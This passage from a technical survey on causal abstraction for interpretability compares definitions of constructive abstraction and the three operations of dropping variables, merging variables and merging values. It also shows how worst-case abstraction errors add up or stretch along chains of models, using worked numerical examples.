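Later definitions mostly avoid the problem by limiting which interventions a link has to cover. Lorenz and Tull define the composite's intervention map as the composition of the links' partial maps, so the composite excludes do(B = 1) because link 1 does. Their version of constructive abstraction also takes the groups of variables as given and requires agreement only for interventions on whole groups. In the counterexample, Z corresponds to Y, and Y corresponds to A and B together, so only interventions that set both A and B count for Z. The composite is therefore a constructive abstraction by their definition but not by Beckers and Halpern's, even though Lorenz and Tull cite the latter as their source.

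Xia and Bareinboim (2024) also use clusters to restrict interventions in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, which studies how to learn a high-level model from limited data. They put the low-level variables into separate clusters, group each cluster's values into classes, and drop any variable outside the clusters. They then compare the two models only on quantities whose interventions fix whole clusters. They define this for a single abstraction, but applying it twice to the counterexample naturally gives one cluster containing B and A, with pairs of values in the same class if they agree on A. The comparison therefore excludes interventions on B alone.

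Xia and Bareinboim's example of a cancer drug shows what this convention leaves out. Patients can take two doses, and the high-level model has one variable for whether they took both. Wealth affects who takes the doses, but it belongs to no cluster, so the high-level model omits it. That model correctly predicts that forcing everyone to take both doses would lead to recovery in 50% of cases. In the low-level model, 34% of patients take both doses. The example's equations imply that this share would rise to 64% if an intervention made everyone wealthy and fall to 4% if it made nobody wealthy. Beckers and Halpern's computed ω would translate either intervention to doing nothing, so the high-level model would wrongly predict that the share stays at 34%. Xia and Bareinboim never use the model to predict the effects of interventions on wealth.

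Other authors keep the computed ω but relax the demand on the detailed model's intervention set. The restatement in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) takes that set as given and requires only that its translations include every intervention on the simpler model. Links of this kind compose because link 1 reaches every intervention on the middle model. Whatever set link 2 uses there has counterparts in the detailed model, and the composed link can be restricted to those counterparts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues likewise give a second definition of constructive abstraction in which each model comes with a stated set of interventions. But Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, still require a constructive abstraction to include every intervention that has a translation, so the counterexample also applies to their definition.

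Two papers can therefore both report a "constructive abstraction" but use definitions that behave differently in a chain, so readers need to check the definitions before combining the results.

### Strict definitions or declared sets

Strict definitions make it hard to protect a claim by choosing convenient experiments. Beckers and Halpern note that a small set of allowed interventions puts few constraints on the high-level model, which can then be almost arbitrary everywhere else. Strong abstraction needs no separate list of allowed interventions, so readers can interpret the claim without asking which experiments the researcher had in mind. It also usefully detects the error in the counterexample, where someone who forces B to 1 and relies on the top model will get the wrong value for O. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the notion that arises most often in practice,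 and *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) calls it "stricter and typically more useful" than the general relation.

However, many interventions have no sensible high-level meaning, and Beckers and colleagues themselves defend allowed sets on this ground. Some low-level interventions set only part of a high-level variable, and some high-level interventions may make no sense, such as changing the temperature in the ideal gas law while holding pressure and volume fixed. The energy and pixel examples are usable only with declared sets of allowed interventions.

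The strict demand is especially hard for neural networks to meet. If the location L represents S, the neurons in the layers before it usually belong to no group. Provided that τ assigns a value to every state of the network, the computed ω translates overwriting one of these neurons alone into doing nothing. But L depends on these neurons, so overwriting one will generally change S. The middle model would then fail as a strong abstraction of nearly any network that computes S from earlier layers, even if every transplant at L gave the right answer. A claim about what S does once it has been computed should not depend on what happens when someone disturbs the computation of S.

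For chains, τ-abstraction with a declared set is the best compromise. It removes the free choice of ω, which made the example with X₁ and X₂ possible, and it still composes. However, the declared set may be too small to be interesting, and the definition doesn't prevent this. Researchers can compensate by stating the set alongside the result and directly testing the interventions that the composite τ translates but the chain does not cover. In the counterexample, these tests take 24 runs, one for each of the 12 interventions on each of the two inputs. In a network, there are usually too many such interventions to test them all, but even a sample of interventions on discarded neurons would show which parts of the computation the final model leaves out.

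## How do dropping variables, merging variables and merging values interact?

Every alignment consists of dropping some variables, merging the rest into groups, and merging values. A chain of alignments, however long, amounts to the same three steps. The first two steps are exact in any model without cycles, provided that experimenters don't intervene on the dropped variables and always set all the variables in a merged group together. Merging values, however, is exact only if the merged values have the same effects at the coarser level.

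### The three operations

An alignment consists of groups of low-level variables and maps that translate their values. Geiger and colleagues single out three simple kinds of alignment:

| Operation | Groups | What drops out | Value maps | In the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | one variable each | the unwanted variables | leave values unchanged | discard every neuron except those at L, at the location of c and at the output |
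| Variable merge | any number of variables each | nothing | leave tuples of values unchanged | treat the neurons at L as one variable whose value is a vector |
| Value merge | one variable each | nothing | may send several values to one | assign the vectors at L to values of S |

Any alignment can be written as a marginalization, followed by a variable merge and then a value merge (their Proposition 40). The proof drops the variables that belong to no group, merges each group into one variable, and applies the alignment's maps to the resulting tuples.

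Marginalization also has to reconnect the remaining variables, so that a and b affect O directly once S is dropped from the middle model. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, call a path between two kept variables that runs only through dropped ones a "mediated adjacency". If a dropped variable affects two kept ones, it becomes a hidden common cause of both.

Their definition of abstraction has the same three parts: a set of variables to keep, a map from these to the high-level variables, and a value map for each high-level variable. Any choice of these counts as an abstraction as long as the maps reach everything in the high-level model, so how far the two models disagree is measured separately. Similarly, Proposition 40 splits a translation into three steps but does not guarantee that any high-level model is exact under that translation.

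### Reducing a long chain to three steps

Two successive alignments compose into a single alignment. Each variable in the last model gets the union of the low-level groups for its middle-level variables, and its map applies the first link's maps and then the second's. Suppose a network stores the tens digit T of a number S in one set of neurons and the units digit U in another. The first link aligns each set with its digit, and the second merges T and U into S = 10T + U. The composite then aligns S with the union of the two sets, and its map reads off T and U and computes 10T + U. A third link that keeps only the parity of S adds a step to the map but doesn't change which neurons are aligned.

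The composite drops everything that either link drops, including the neurons that encode a variable only the later link drops. For example, the parity link drops a and b, so the composite drops the input neurons that encode them.

Since the composite is an alignment, Proposition 40 splits it into three steps again. A chain of ten links therefore has a normal form with one marginalization, one variable merge and one value merge. The intermediate models usually differ from those in the original chain, because the normal form drops variables first and merges values last.

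Whether exactness also carries over depends on the intervention map ω. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling, Zur and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same paper, translates only interventions that set whole groups. The composite alignment's ω is then the first link's ω followed by the second's, so Lemma 5 applies and constructive abstractions compose. The preprint instead computes ω from the state map, as Beckers and Halpern do, so the counterexample with B, A and O from the previous section applies to it.

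With the journal version's ω, only the value merge, the last step of the normal form, can fail to be exact. Marginalization is exact in a model without cycles because ω leaves out interventions on dropped variables. The variable merge is exact because setting a tuple is the same as setting all its members. The composite is therefore exact if and only if the value merge is. The "if" direction is Lemma 5, and the "only if" direction follows from the argument that recovers a later link from a chain whose first link is exact. A researcher can check whether a long chain holds from end to end by checking only whether the value merge is exact.

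### Variable merges and cycles

Merging variables loses no information, but it can create a cycle in an acyclic model. Suppose A₁ is an input, B = A₁ + 1 and A₂ = 2B. If we merge A₁ and A₂ into one variable A = (A₁, A₂), then B depends on A's first entry, and A's second entry depends on B.

The abstraction is still exact here despite the cycle. If the input is 3, the only state that satisfies both mechanisms is A = (3, 8) and B = 4, as in the original model. Setting A to (5, 0) makes B equal to 6, and setting B to 10 makes A equal to (3, 20), also as in the original. But a program that computes one variable at a time can no longer run the model, because computing each of A and B requires the other's value. Geiger and colleagues allow cycles and warn that abstraction generally creates them. They abstract the bubble sort algorithm into a cyclic model in which any sorted list satisfies the equations.

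Methods that assume an acyclic model need to exclude such merges. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) accepts a group only if no variable outside it is both an effect of one member and a cause of another. This rule forbids merging A₁ and A₂. If we drop B first, however, then A₂ = 2(A₁ + 1), and merging A₁ with A₂ creates no loop between variables. Read literally, the rule excludes this merge as well, although it would be harmless.

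### When merging values is exact

A value merge is exact if, for every variable X, whenever two settings of X's causes become the same after merging, the values that X's mechanism produces from them do too. Xia and Bareinboim call this the abstract invariance condition. If it holds, each variable has a well-defined coarse mechanism. In a model without cycles, running the model and then merging values therefore gives the same result as merging first and then running the coarse model, since the two agree at each variable in turn, starting from the inputs. If the condition fails for some X and experimenters may set all of X's causes, the merge is not exact, because two interventions with the same translation have different coarse results.

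The parity model passes. The threshold model, which records only whether S and O are at least 10, fails even when c keeps its exact value. With c = 1, S = 0 gives O = 1 and S = 9 gives O = 10, so the model merges these two values of S but not the resulting values of O.

The way S's values are merged must also be compatible with the way O's values are merged. If O keeps its exact value, no two values of S can merge, since they give different sums for the same c. Some threshold merges are compatible, though. For example, a top model that records only whether S is 18, whether c is 9 and whether O is 27 is exact, because O is 27 only when S and c are both at their maximum.

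Total cholesterol also fails when we merge values. Merging LDL and HDL into a pair is exact for interventions that fix both, but replacing the pair with its sum is not. A different function of the pair might work. For example, if risk depended only on the difference between LDL and HDL, we could merge all pairs with the same difference.

Philosophers have discussed the same condition as a question of choosing the right grain. Geiger and colleagues cite Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that a patch's crimson colour made the bird peck suggests that a scarlet patch would not have. Merging all shades of red removes this false suggestion, and the merge is exact because every shade makes the bird peck.

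In statistics, the condition appears as the standard assumption that a treatment has no versions with different outcomes. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* gives the example of a study that records whether a patient took aspirin but not whether the dose was 300, 400, 500 or 600 mg. Merging the doses is a valid abstraction as long as every dose has the same outcome for each patient.

The same paper shows that after merging values, setting a variable to the value it already has can change the outcome, though it should change nothing. Suppose a patient takes a low dose of a drug and recovers, but would not recover on a high dose. If we merge the two doses into "treated", the patient is treated and recovers. But if the only experiment on record forces the high dose, then in the coarse model the patient does not recover when forced to be treated. If we also record what happens under the forced low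 dose, no coarse model exists, because forcing treatment would have to lead to both recovery and no recovery. The paper proves that every anomaly of this kind can arise from merging in a well-behaved detailed model.

The condition still applies when a high-level model is built mechanically from an alignment. The preprint by Geiger and colleagues describes a procedure for this called *constructive translation*. Roughly, a high-level value counts as a solution, given the other variables, if at least one detailed state that maps to it agrees with the detailed mechanisms. In their Example 4, X is 0 or 1, with default 0, and Y = X + 2. The alignment sends both values of X to "True" and leaves Y unchanged. Since Y can be 2 or 3 when X is "True", the constructed model has two solutions, (True, 2) and (True, 3). The detailed model has only one, X = 0 and Y = 2, so the constructed model is not an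 abstraction of it.

A better recipe would not help, because setting X to 0 and setting X to 1 both translate to setting the merged variable to "True", even though Y is 2 in one case and 3 in the other. Geiger and colleagues leave the question of when the recipe succeeds for future work. The journal version omits the recipe and Example 4 and defines the three operations only as alignments.

### The order of the steps

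The normal form merges variables before values, and this order matters. Suppose a model has two bits and we want a single variable for their parity. We can merge the bits into a pair and then merge (0, 0) with (1, 1) and (0, 1) with (1, 0). The only way to merge values first is to merge a bit's 0 and 1, which loses the parity.

There are 15 ways to sort the four pairs into classes, and coarsening the bits separately can produce only the four that keep both bits, just the first, just the second, or neither. Parity is among the other 11. Moving a value merge after a variable merge always works, because coarsening two variables separately and then pairing them gives the same result as pairing them and then coarsening each entry. This is why Proposition 40 can put the value merge last without losing any alignment.

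Geiger and colleagues treat abstract interpretation, a method for analysing programs, as the special case of causal abstraction in which each high-level variable stands for a single low-level one, so no variables are merged. Such an analysis can replace every number in a program with its sign, but if a quantity is spread over several variables, those variables must be merged first.

The order also matters when a chain coarsens one variable at a time. Replacing S with its parity first, while leaving c and O unchanged, is not exact. With c = 2, S = 5 gives O = 7 and S = 7 gives O = 9, so the parity of S and the value of c don't determine O. Replacing O with its parity first is exact, since S and c determine whether O is odd. Coarsening S and then c is also exact, because the parity of O depends only on the parities of S and c. Both chains end at the same parity model, but only the second has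 exact links throughout.

If the full value merge is exact and the model has no cycles, we can merge values one variable at a time, working backwards from the output, and every link in the chain will be exact. When we reach a variable, we have already merged the values of everything it affects. The condition for the full merge covers states that differ only in that variable, so it guarantees that the link is exact. Working forwards from the inputs gives no such guarantee, so if a link in the middle of a chain fails, we should test the last model directly before rejecting it.

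A similar thing happens if a link coarsens a variable that a later link drops. Replacing S with "at least 10" or "below 10" is not exact in the middle model, even if a, b, c and O keep their exact values, because the coarsened S and c no longer determine O. Dropping S afterwards leaves the input-output model O = a + b + c, which is exact for interventions on the inputs and the output. The normal form drops S first, so it has no threshold step.

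### A published example that fails

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three steps with a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden neurons and one output:

Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = x₁ + x₂, Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃).

At most one of Y₁ and Y₂ is positive, and it equals the distance between the two inputs. The output Z is half the sum of the inputs plus half the distance between them, which equals the larger input. On the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons are 1, 0 and 3, and Z is 2.

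They first drop Y₃, so that Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂). They then merge Y₁ and Y₂ into a pair, and finally merge the pair's values into a single bit, Y\*, which is 1 if x₁ is at least x₂ and 0 otherwise. In this model, Z equals x₁ if Y\* is 1 and x₂ if Y\* is 0. The model is appealing because it describes the network as comparing the two numbers and then selecting the larger one. They present it as a constructive abstraction.

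The value map mistakenly assigns 1 whenever Y₁ ≥ 0. Since Y₁ is never negative, the map returns 1 on every input. Assigning 1 when Y₁ ≥ Y₂ instead gives the intended bit. With this correction, the high-level model and the network agree on all inputs, and therefore under all interventions on the inputs.

The larger problem appears when we intervene on the hidden neurons. Suppose we run the network on the base input (2, 1) but set Y₁ and Y₂ to their values on the source input (9, 1), which are 8 and 0. The network outputs ½(8 + 0 + 3) = 5.5. In the high-level model, Y\* is 1 for both inputs, so the intervention changes nothing and the output is 2. The intervention sets the whole group of neurons that maps to Y\*, so the abstraction claim must cover it under both versions' definitions of ω.

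The error occurs for most pairs of base and source. For a base (x₁, x₂) and a source (s₁, s₂), the network outputs half of x₁ + x₂ plus half the distance between s₁ and s₂. The high-level model outputs x₁ if s₁ is at least s₂ and x₂ otherwise. The two agree only if s₁ − s₂ = x₁ − x₂, in which case the transplant puts back the values that were already there. For whole-number inputs from 1 to 10, this holds for 670 of the 10,000 pairs, so interchange intervention accuracy for Y\* is 6.7%, although ordinary accuracy is 100%.

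The pairs (1, 0) and (8, 0) both become 1 but have different effects on Z, which violates the condition on value merges. Pairs with the same sum have the same effect, because Y₁ and Y₂ affect Z only through their sum. Merging those pairs gives an exact model with D = |x₁ − x₂| and Z = ½(x₁ + x₂ + D). Adding the two components works here, unlike for cholesterol, because Z gives both the same weight. The exact model also describes a different algorithm, in which the network computes how far apart the numbers are and nothing downstream depends on which one is larger.

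*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes the example uncorrected, with the slip in the value map, and calls the model at each step a constructive abstraction of the previous one. Proposition 40 is unaffected because it does not depend on the example.

### Merging values that have different effects

Researchers often cannot avoid merges that violate the condition. Compressing an image to a few numbers discards information, and it is hard to check whether the lost information affects anything downstream. One response is to tolerate some error and measure it. Xia and Bareinboim instead change what a high-level intervention means, so that it stands for a random choice among the low-level interventions it merges.

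Their example has two insurance companies that sell three plans. Insurers approve claims with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 and 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, and an analyst records only "cheap" or "expensive". Forcing a customer to have a cheap plan is then ambiguous, since the approval probability could be 0.9 or 0.1. Xia and Bareinboim weight the two plans by how often each company sells them:

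| | Share of plan 1 | Share of plan 2 | Plan 1 among cheap plans | Approval under "set plan to cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 40% | 10% | 80% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| Company 2 | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 |

The example gives each company half of the customers, so the overall effect of a cheap plan is an approval rate of 0.5. The paper reports 0.596 because its final calculation weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3.

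To construct the high-level model, Xia and Bareinboim split each variable into a part that the model keeps and a part that it treats as unobserved noise. For the plan, the kept part is "cheap" or "expensive", and the noise determines which cheap plan it is. The noise follows the distribution of the detailed values given their causes. They prove that the resulting model, which they call a *projected abstraction*, gives the right answer to every high-level question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, as long as interventions have this averaged meaning.

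Merging values in this way amounts to dropping part of a variable, and it has the same side effect as marginalization. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. After the merge, the company also affects approval directly, because it carries information about which cheap plan a customer has. Xia and Bareinboim add such connections to the graph when a merged variable violates the condition. The variable's causes gain direct arrows to its effects, and any two of its effects gain a hidden common cause. Xia and Bareinboim prove that the enlarged graph captures all the constraints on the high-level variables, so researchers can use standard methods on it to decide which causal effects they can estimate from data.

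Xia and Bareinboim tested whether the extra connections are necessary by training three neural models to estimate the effect of a coloured image of a handwritten digit on a colour label, given the digit. Two of the models merged all images into "light" or "dark", and only one of these had the extra connections. The error of the model with the connections fell as the sample grew, but the model without them could not learn the right answer however much data it had. The third model worked on the full images. Its error also fell with more data, but stayed higher than that of the model with the merge and the extra connections.

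In another experiment, the models had to generate images in which digit and colour were correlated, so that zeros were usually red and fives cyan. A good causal model should produce zeros of all colours if we set the digit to 0, and cyan zeros if we ask what images of fives would have looked like as zeros. An earlier method by the same researchers worked reasonably well with a 16-dimensional representation of the image but failed with one bit. Sampling the lost information as noise reproduced the images even with one bit. The comparison uses sample images, so it shows that this method can work under extreme compression but not how precisely.

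The digit example shows that averaging loses information about individual runs. Take the threshold model with c = 1, and suppose that a and b are independent and equally likely to be any digit. Of the 55 pairs of digits whose sum is below 10, only the ten that sum to 9 make O at least 10. When S is below 10, the projected model therefore gives a probability of 10/55, or about 18%, that O is at least 10. This is correct on average, but the network's output is deterministic, and the high-level model can't predict whether it is at least 10 in any one of these runs. The probability also depends on how the inputs are distributed. If a and b never exceed 4, their sum never reaches 9, and the probability is zero.

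Averaged merges of a single variable do compose if every link uses the same distribution. Suppose a second link merges "cheap" and "expensive" into "any plan". Half of company 1's customers have cheap plans, so the chain gives an approval rate of 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82. Merging all three plans at once gives the same rate, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82. But if the second link took its weights from a population in which 80% of company 1's customers had cheap plans, the chain would give 0.772. Exact value merges don't need a shared distribution, because they hold for any distribution of inputs.

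## How do worst-case errors add up along a chain?

Worst-case errors at most add up along a chain, as long as the measure of distance meets two conditions. For example, if the middle model is within 0.1 of the network on every allowed intervention, and the top model is within 0.1 of the middle model, then the top model is within 0.2 of the network. Distances between states, such as the difference between two totals, often fail one of the conditions, because translating a state to the next model can increase an earlier error. The errors then need weights, and the weighted sum can grow much faster than the number of links.

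Bounds of this kind matter because exact links are rare. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) attributes this partly to the purpose of abstraction, which is to shrink a model by ignoring minor differences, and partly to learning from data, which yields only approximate models.

### The error of one link

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) have the researcher specify, for each intervention on the simpler model, a probability distribution over ways to carry it out on the detailed model. In the digit example, do(S = 5) might mean pasting into L the vector from a randomly chosen input with a + b = 5.

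The first route is then to run the simpler model. The second is to draw a detailed intervention at random, run the detailed model and translate its state with τ. Each route gives a probability distribution over the simpler model's states. The *worst-case abstraction error* of the link is the largest distance between these two distributions that any intervention on the simpler model produces.

The error depends on how experimenters carry out the interventions. Replacing LDL and HDL with total cholesterol causes a small error if experimenters only prescribe diets with similar effects on both, and a large one if they may prescribe any diet. The error also depends on which interventions count, as exactness does, so *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) takes the maximum error over a chosen set of interventions and outcomes.

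### Why the errors add

Let A, B and C again be the network, the middle model and the parity model. Let ε₁ be the error of the link from A to B, and ε₂ the error of the link from B to C. For any intervention k on C, we can compare three distributions over the states of C:

- P is the result of running C under k.
- Q is the result of drawing an intervention on B that carries out k, running B and translating with τ₂.
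- R is the result of drawing an intervention on B in the same way, drawing one on A that carries it out, running A, and translating with τ₁ and then τ₂.

The chain's error for k is the distance d(P, R). By the triangle inequality, a direct route is never longer than a detour:

d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R).

The distance d(P, Q) is at most ε₂ by definition. Q and R both start by drawing an intervention j on B with the same probabilities, and both end by applying τ₂. They differ only in between, where Q uses the states of B under j and R uses the translated states of A. These are at most ε₁ apart for every j. If neither drawing j nor applying τ₂ can increase a distance, d(Q, R) is at most ε₁, and the chain's error is at most ε₁ + ε₂.

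Rischel and Weichwald write this as error(fg) ≤ error(f) + error(g) in their Proposition 2.12. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that the error of a longer chain is at most the sum of the errors of its links. The proof uses only the triangle inequality and the fact that further processing never increases the distance, so the same bound holds for any other distance with these two properties.

As with exact links, the first link must cover every intervention on B that the second link uses.

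### Which distances have the two properties?

Rischel and Weichwald use the *Jensen-Shannon distance*. Suppose we flip a fair coin to decide whether to draw a state from P or Q, then show someone the state but not the result of the flip. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information the state gives them about the result, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. The distance is zero if P and Q are the same and largest if they never produce the same state.

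The processing property follows from this definition because translating a state cannot add information about the coin. Drawing j at random at the start reveals no more than the most revealing j would, even to someone who knows which j was drawn.

The maximum error is 1 with logarithms to base 2 and about 0.83 with natural logarithms, which the published examples use. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) gives one such example. The probability of lung cancer is 12% for non-smokers and 62% for smokers in a detailed model, and 20% and 70% in a high-level model. The error is about 0.077.

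Rischel and Weichwald chose an information-theoretic distance because it does not require a metric on the states. Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the metric, who might give a variable for gender a weight of 0 and a variable for height a weight of 1. Rischel and Weichwald object that this forces researchers to decide how important each high-level variable is before they know whether the abstraction is good. They also argue that a researcher who knows the model's purpose well enough to choose a metric could evaluate the model directly on that purpose.

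However, a distance that ignores the size of a mistake works poorly for deterministic networks. If the middle model predicts O = 7, the Jensen-Shannon distance is the same whether the network outputs 8 or 27. If there is also only one way to carry out each intervention, every distribution puts all its probability on a single state, so each link's error is either zero or the maximum. When both links have the maximum error, their sum is twice the largest possible error, so it doesn't constrain the error of the whole chain.

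Choosing at random among several ways of carrying out an intervention gives intermediate distances, but the square root exaggerates rare failures. If the network disagrees with the middle model for 1% of the vectors that represent S = 5, the distance is about 0.06, and at 10% it is about 0.19. For three links that each fail 1% of the time on their worst intervention, the bound is 0.18, which would allow the whole chain to fail about 9% of the time. *Total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, also has both properties, and it limits the chain's failure rate to 3%. Total variation gives a much tighter bound when the models are deterministic and only the implementation is random.

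The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of two distributions' probabilities for each outcome and averages it over the true distribution. Rischel and Weichwald use a model of two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature to show how serious this problem can be. Each air conditioner has 100 settings, and the temperature is a number from 1 to 100. One simplification removes the second air conditioner's influence on the temperature, and another then removes the first's.

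With both air conditioners set to 100, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for both together, which is more than their sum. The original model gives a 39% chance that the temperature is above 1, while the final model gives a very small chance (0.01% in the paper, but about 1.2% when calculated from its equations). With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the errors are 0.2 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 for the whole chain, below the bound of 0.42.

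Rischel and Weichwald prove that for any small ε and large K, there are three distributions for which both steps have KL divergences below ε but the overall divergence exceeds K. Researchers should therefore check which measure an error uses before adding it to others. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* defines worst-case error for any "distance or divergence", and Méloux and colleagues cite two methods that use the KL divergence, averaged over interventions.

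A useful bound does not require a symmetric distance, so predicting f when the truth is g may count as a larger error than the reverse. It is also enough for the triangle inequality to hold after raising distances to a power. For example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence does not satisfy the inequality, but its square root does. If each of n links has divergence e, the chain's divergence is at most n²e, so three links can have up to nine times the divergence of one.

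### Four ways to compare the levels

Errors also depend on which routes between the models we compare. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) define four measures, each comparing different routes. They translate a simple state or intervention down to the detailed model by spreading the probability evenly over all the detailed values that match it.

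| Measure | One route | The other route |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | intervene on the detailed model, translate the result up | translate the intervention up, run the simple model |
| Interventional information loss | run the detailed model | translate the intervention up, run the simple model, translate the result down |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | run the simple model | translate the intervention down, run the detailed model, translate the result up |
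| Interventional superresolution consistency | translate the intervention down, run the detailed model | run the simple model, translate the result down |

Interventional information loss is never smaller than the other three measures, and interventional superresolution information loss is never larger than the other three. The differences can be large. For example, the parity model is exact under interventional consistency but not under interventional information loss. In the middle model, do(S = 5, c = 2) gives O = 7. The parity model gives only "odd", which translates down to a uniform distribution over the 14 odd numbers from 1 to 27. The Jensen-Shannon distance between that distribution and one with all its probability on 7 is about 0.75, close to the maximum of 0.83.

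Zennaro and colleagues prove the additive bound for all four measures. For the three that translate down, however, the proof assumes that the translation for the whole chain goes through the middle model. This can give a different distribution from spreading evenly over the detailed values. In a variant of the insurance example, insurers always refuse claims under the cheap plans 1 and 2 and always approve them under the expensive plan 3. Merging plans 1 and 2 into "cheap" is exact, and so is merging "cheap" and "expensive" into "any plan" with an approval rate of 1/2. But spreading "any plan" evenly over the three plans gives a rate of 1/3, so the chain has an error although neither link does. Rischel and Weichwald avoid this by having the researcher specify a distribution for each link and applying those distributions in turn along the chain.

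Errors add along a chain of models, but not along a chain of causes within a model. Let X be a fair coin, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 if X and Y differ. Under do(Y = 0) or do(Y = 1), Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A simpler model where Y still copies X, but Z is an independent fair coin, gets the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z exactly right. But under do(X = 1), Z is always 0 in the detailed model and random in the simpler one. Zennaro and colleagues conclude that testing short causal paths does not replace testing longer ones, so computing the worst-case error requires checking many pairs of variables.

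### When the order of the steps matters

An approximate link can combine an approximation, which changes the mechanisms but keeps the variables, with an exact abstraction, which changes the variables without introducing error. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, where treating collisions between particles as frictionless is an approximation and replacing the particles' kinetic energy with temperature is an abstraction.

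They measure error by a distance between states, and take the maximum over all allowed interventions and contexts. If we first abstract exactly and then replace the simpler model by one whose states are always within α of its own, the total error is at most α. If we approximate first, the error is at most kα. To define k, let s′ be the state of the original detailed model and s the state of its approximation, under the same intervention and context. Then k is the largest value of

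(distance between τ(s′) and τ(s)) / (distance between s′ and s)

over all allowed interventions and contexts in which s′ and s differ.

In the earlier network, which stores S as a tens digit T and a units digit U, we can measure the distance between two states by adding the differences in T and in U. An approximation that is sometimes wrong about T by 1 then has α = 1. The exact merge S = 10T + U turns this into an error of 10, so k = 10. If we instead merge first and then approximate S to within 1, the error is at most 1.

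Computing k helps explain why a small error in a detailed model can become a large one later in the chain. It does not reduce the number of experiments, because it requires the distance between τ(s′) and τ(s) for every intervention, and the largest of these distances is already the total error.

Beckers and colleagues also ask whether every approximate abstraction splits into these two parts. It does if τ is constructive, with the approximation first. A polynomial-time algorithm can always find a modified detailed model, with the same variables but different mechanisms, that the simpler model abstracts exactly. The theorem does not limit how far the modified model is from the original, though. For the parity model, a modified middle model could output 1 when S + c is odd and 0 otherwise. The parity model abstracts this modified model exactly, but the modified model's output can be 26 away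 from the true total.

The exact abstraction cannot always come first, even if τ is constructive. In their counterexample, X₂ copies X₁, X₃ copies X₂, and the simpler model merges X₁ and X₃ into a pair. As in the earlier example with A₁ and A₂, this merge creates a cycle, which their definitions do not allow.

### How later links stretch earlier errors

We can generalize k to a factor that depends only on the translation. Let K₂ be the largest factor by which τ₂ can increase the distance between any two states of B. For any intervention i on A, write a for the translated state of A under i, b for the state of B under ω₁(i), and c for the state of C under ω₂(ω₁(i)). Then

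d(τ₂(a), c) ≤ d(τ₂(a), τ₂(b)) + d(τ₂(b), c) ≤ K₂ε₁ + ε₂.

Applying this argument again to a third link gives a total of at most

ε₁K₂K₃ + ε₂K₃ + ε₃.

In general, we bound the total error by multiplying each link's error by the stretching factors of all later links and adding up the results. The first link's factor, K₁, doesn't appear because no error precedes that link. For a chain of three links, if each error is 0.01 and every factor is 3, the bound is 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.13. If every factor is 1, the bound is 0.03.

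The error can reach 0.13 in a small example where each model has one variable, the network's value is 0, and the second and third links translate values by tripling them.

| Model | Previous model's value after translation | Model's own value | Error of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| After link 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After link 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After link 3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Translating the network's value directly to the last model gives 0, so the last model is off by 0.13.

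With ten links and the same numbers, the bound is about 295, compared with 0.1 if no translation stretches distances. If every translation halves distances, the bound stays below 0.02 however long the chain is. When later links stretch distances, the early links usually deserve the most careful testing. In the three-link example, halving the first error lowers the bound from 0.13 to 0.085, while halving the last lowers it only to 0.125.

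Rischel and Weichwald discuss the same problem for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the same two outcomes are 1 apart in one model and 2 apart in the next, even a translation that leaves the outcomes unchanged doubles the distance. They note that the additive bound holds if no translation increases distances.

Part of the stretching therefore comes from the choice of units. A researcher who cares only about the last model can measure every link's error in that model's units, by translating both states into it before comparing them. The errors in the example are then 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01, and they add without further factors. This requires knowing the last model in advance, so it doesn't help someone who wants to publish an error figure for a middle model that others will simplify in their own ways.

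Translations from continuous activations to discrete values are a harder case. Two vectors at L can be almost identical but lie on opposite sides of the boundary between S = 5 and S = 6, so no finite K exists. This doesn't matter in the first link of a chain. But if the first link replaces the network with a close approximation and a later link reads off S, an arbitrarily small error in the activations can change S. The bound is then useless unless the approximation's errors are too small to move any activation across a boundary.

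### Why a fixed tolerance is not transitive

Researchers often count a simpler model as adequate if its error is within a set tolerance, as in the definition of a faithful interpretation mentioned earlier. Even if each model in a chain is adequate for the one before it, and no link magnifies earlier errors, the last model may not be adequate for the first. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and each model gives a total one higher than the model before it. Every link is within tolerance, but the total is off by 2 after two links and by 10 after ten.

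To keep a chain within a tolerance, we have to divide the tolerance among the links. If a chain of three links must stay within 0.03, each link can have an error of 0.01 if no translation stretches distances, but only about 0.0023 if each translation triples them. If a model's error already uses up the tolerance, there is no room for further simplification.

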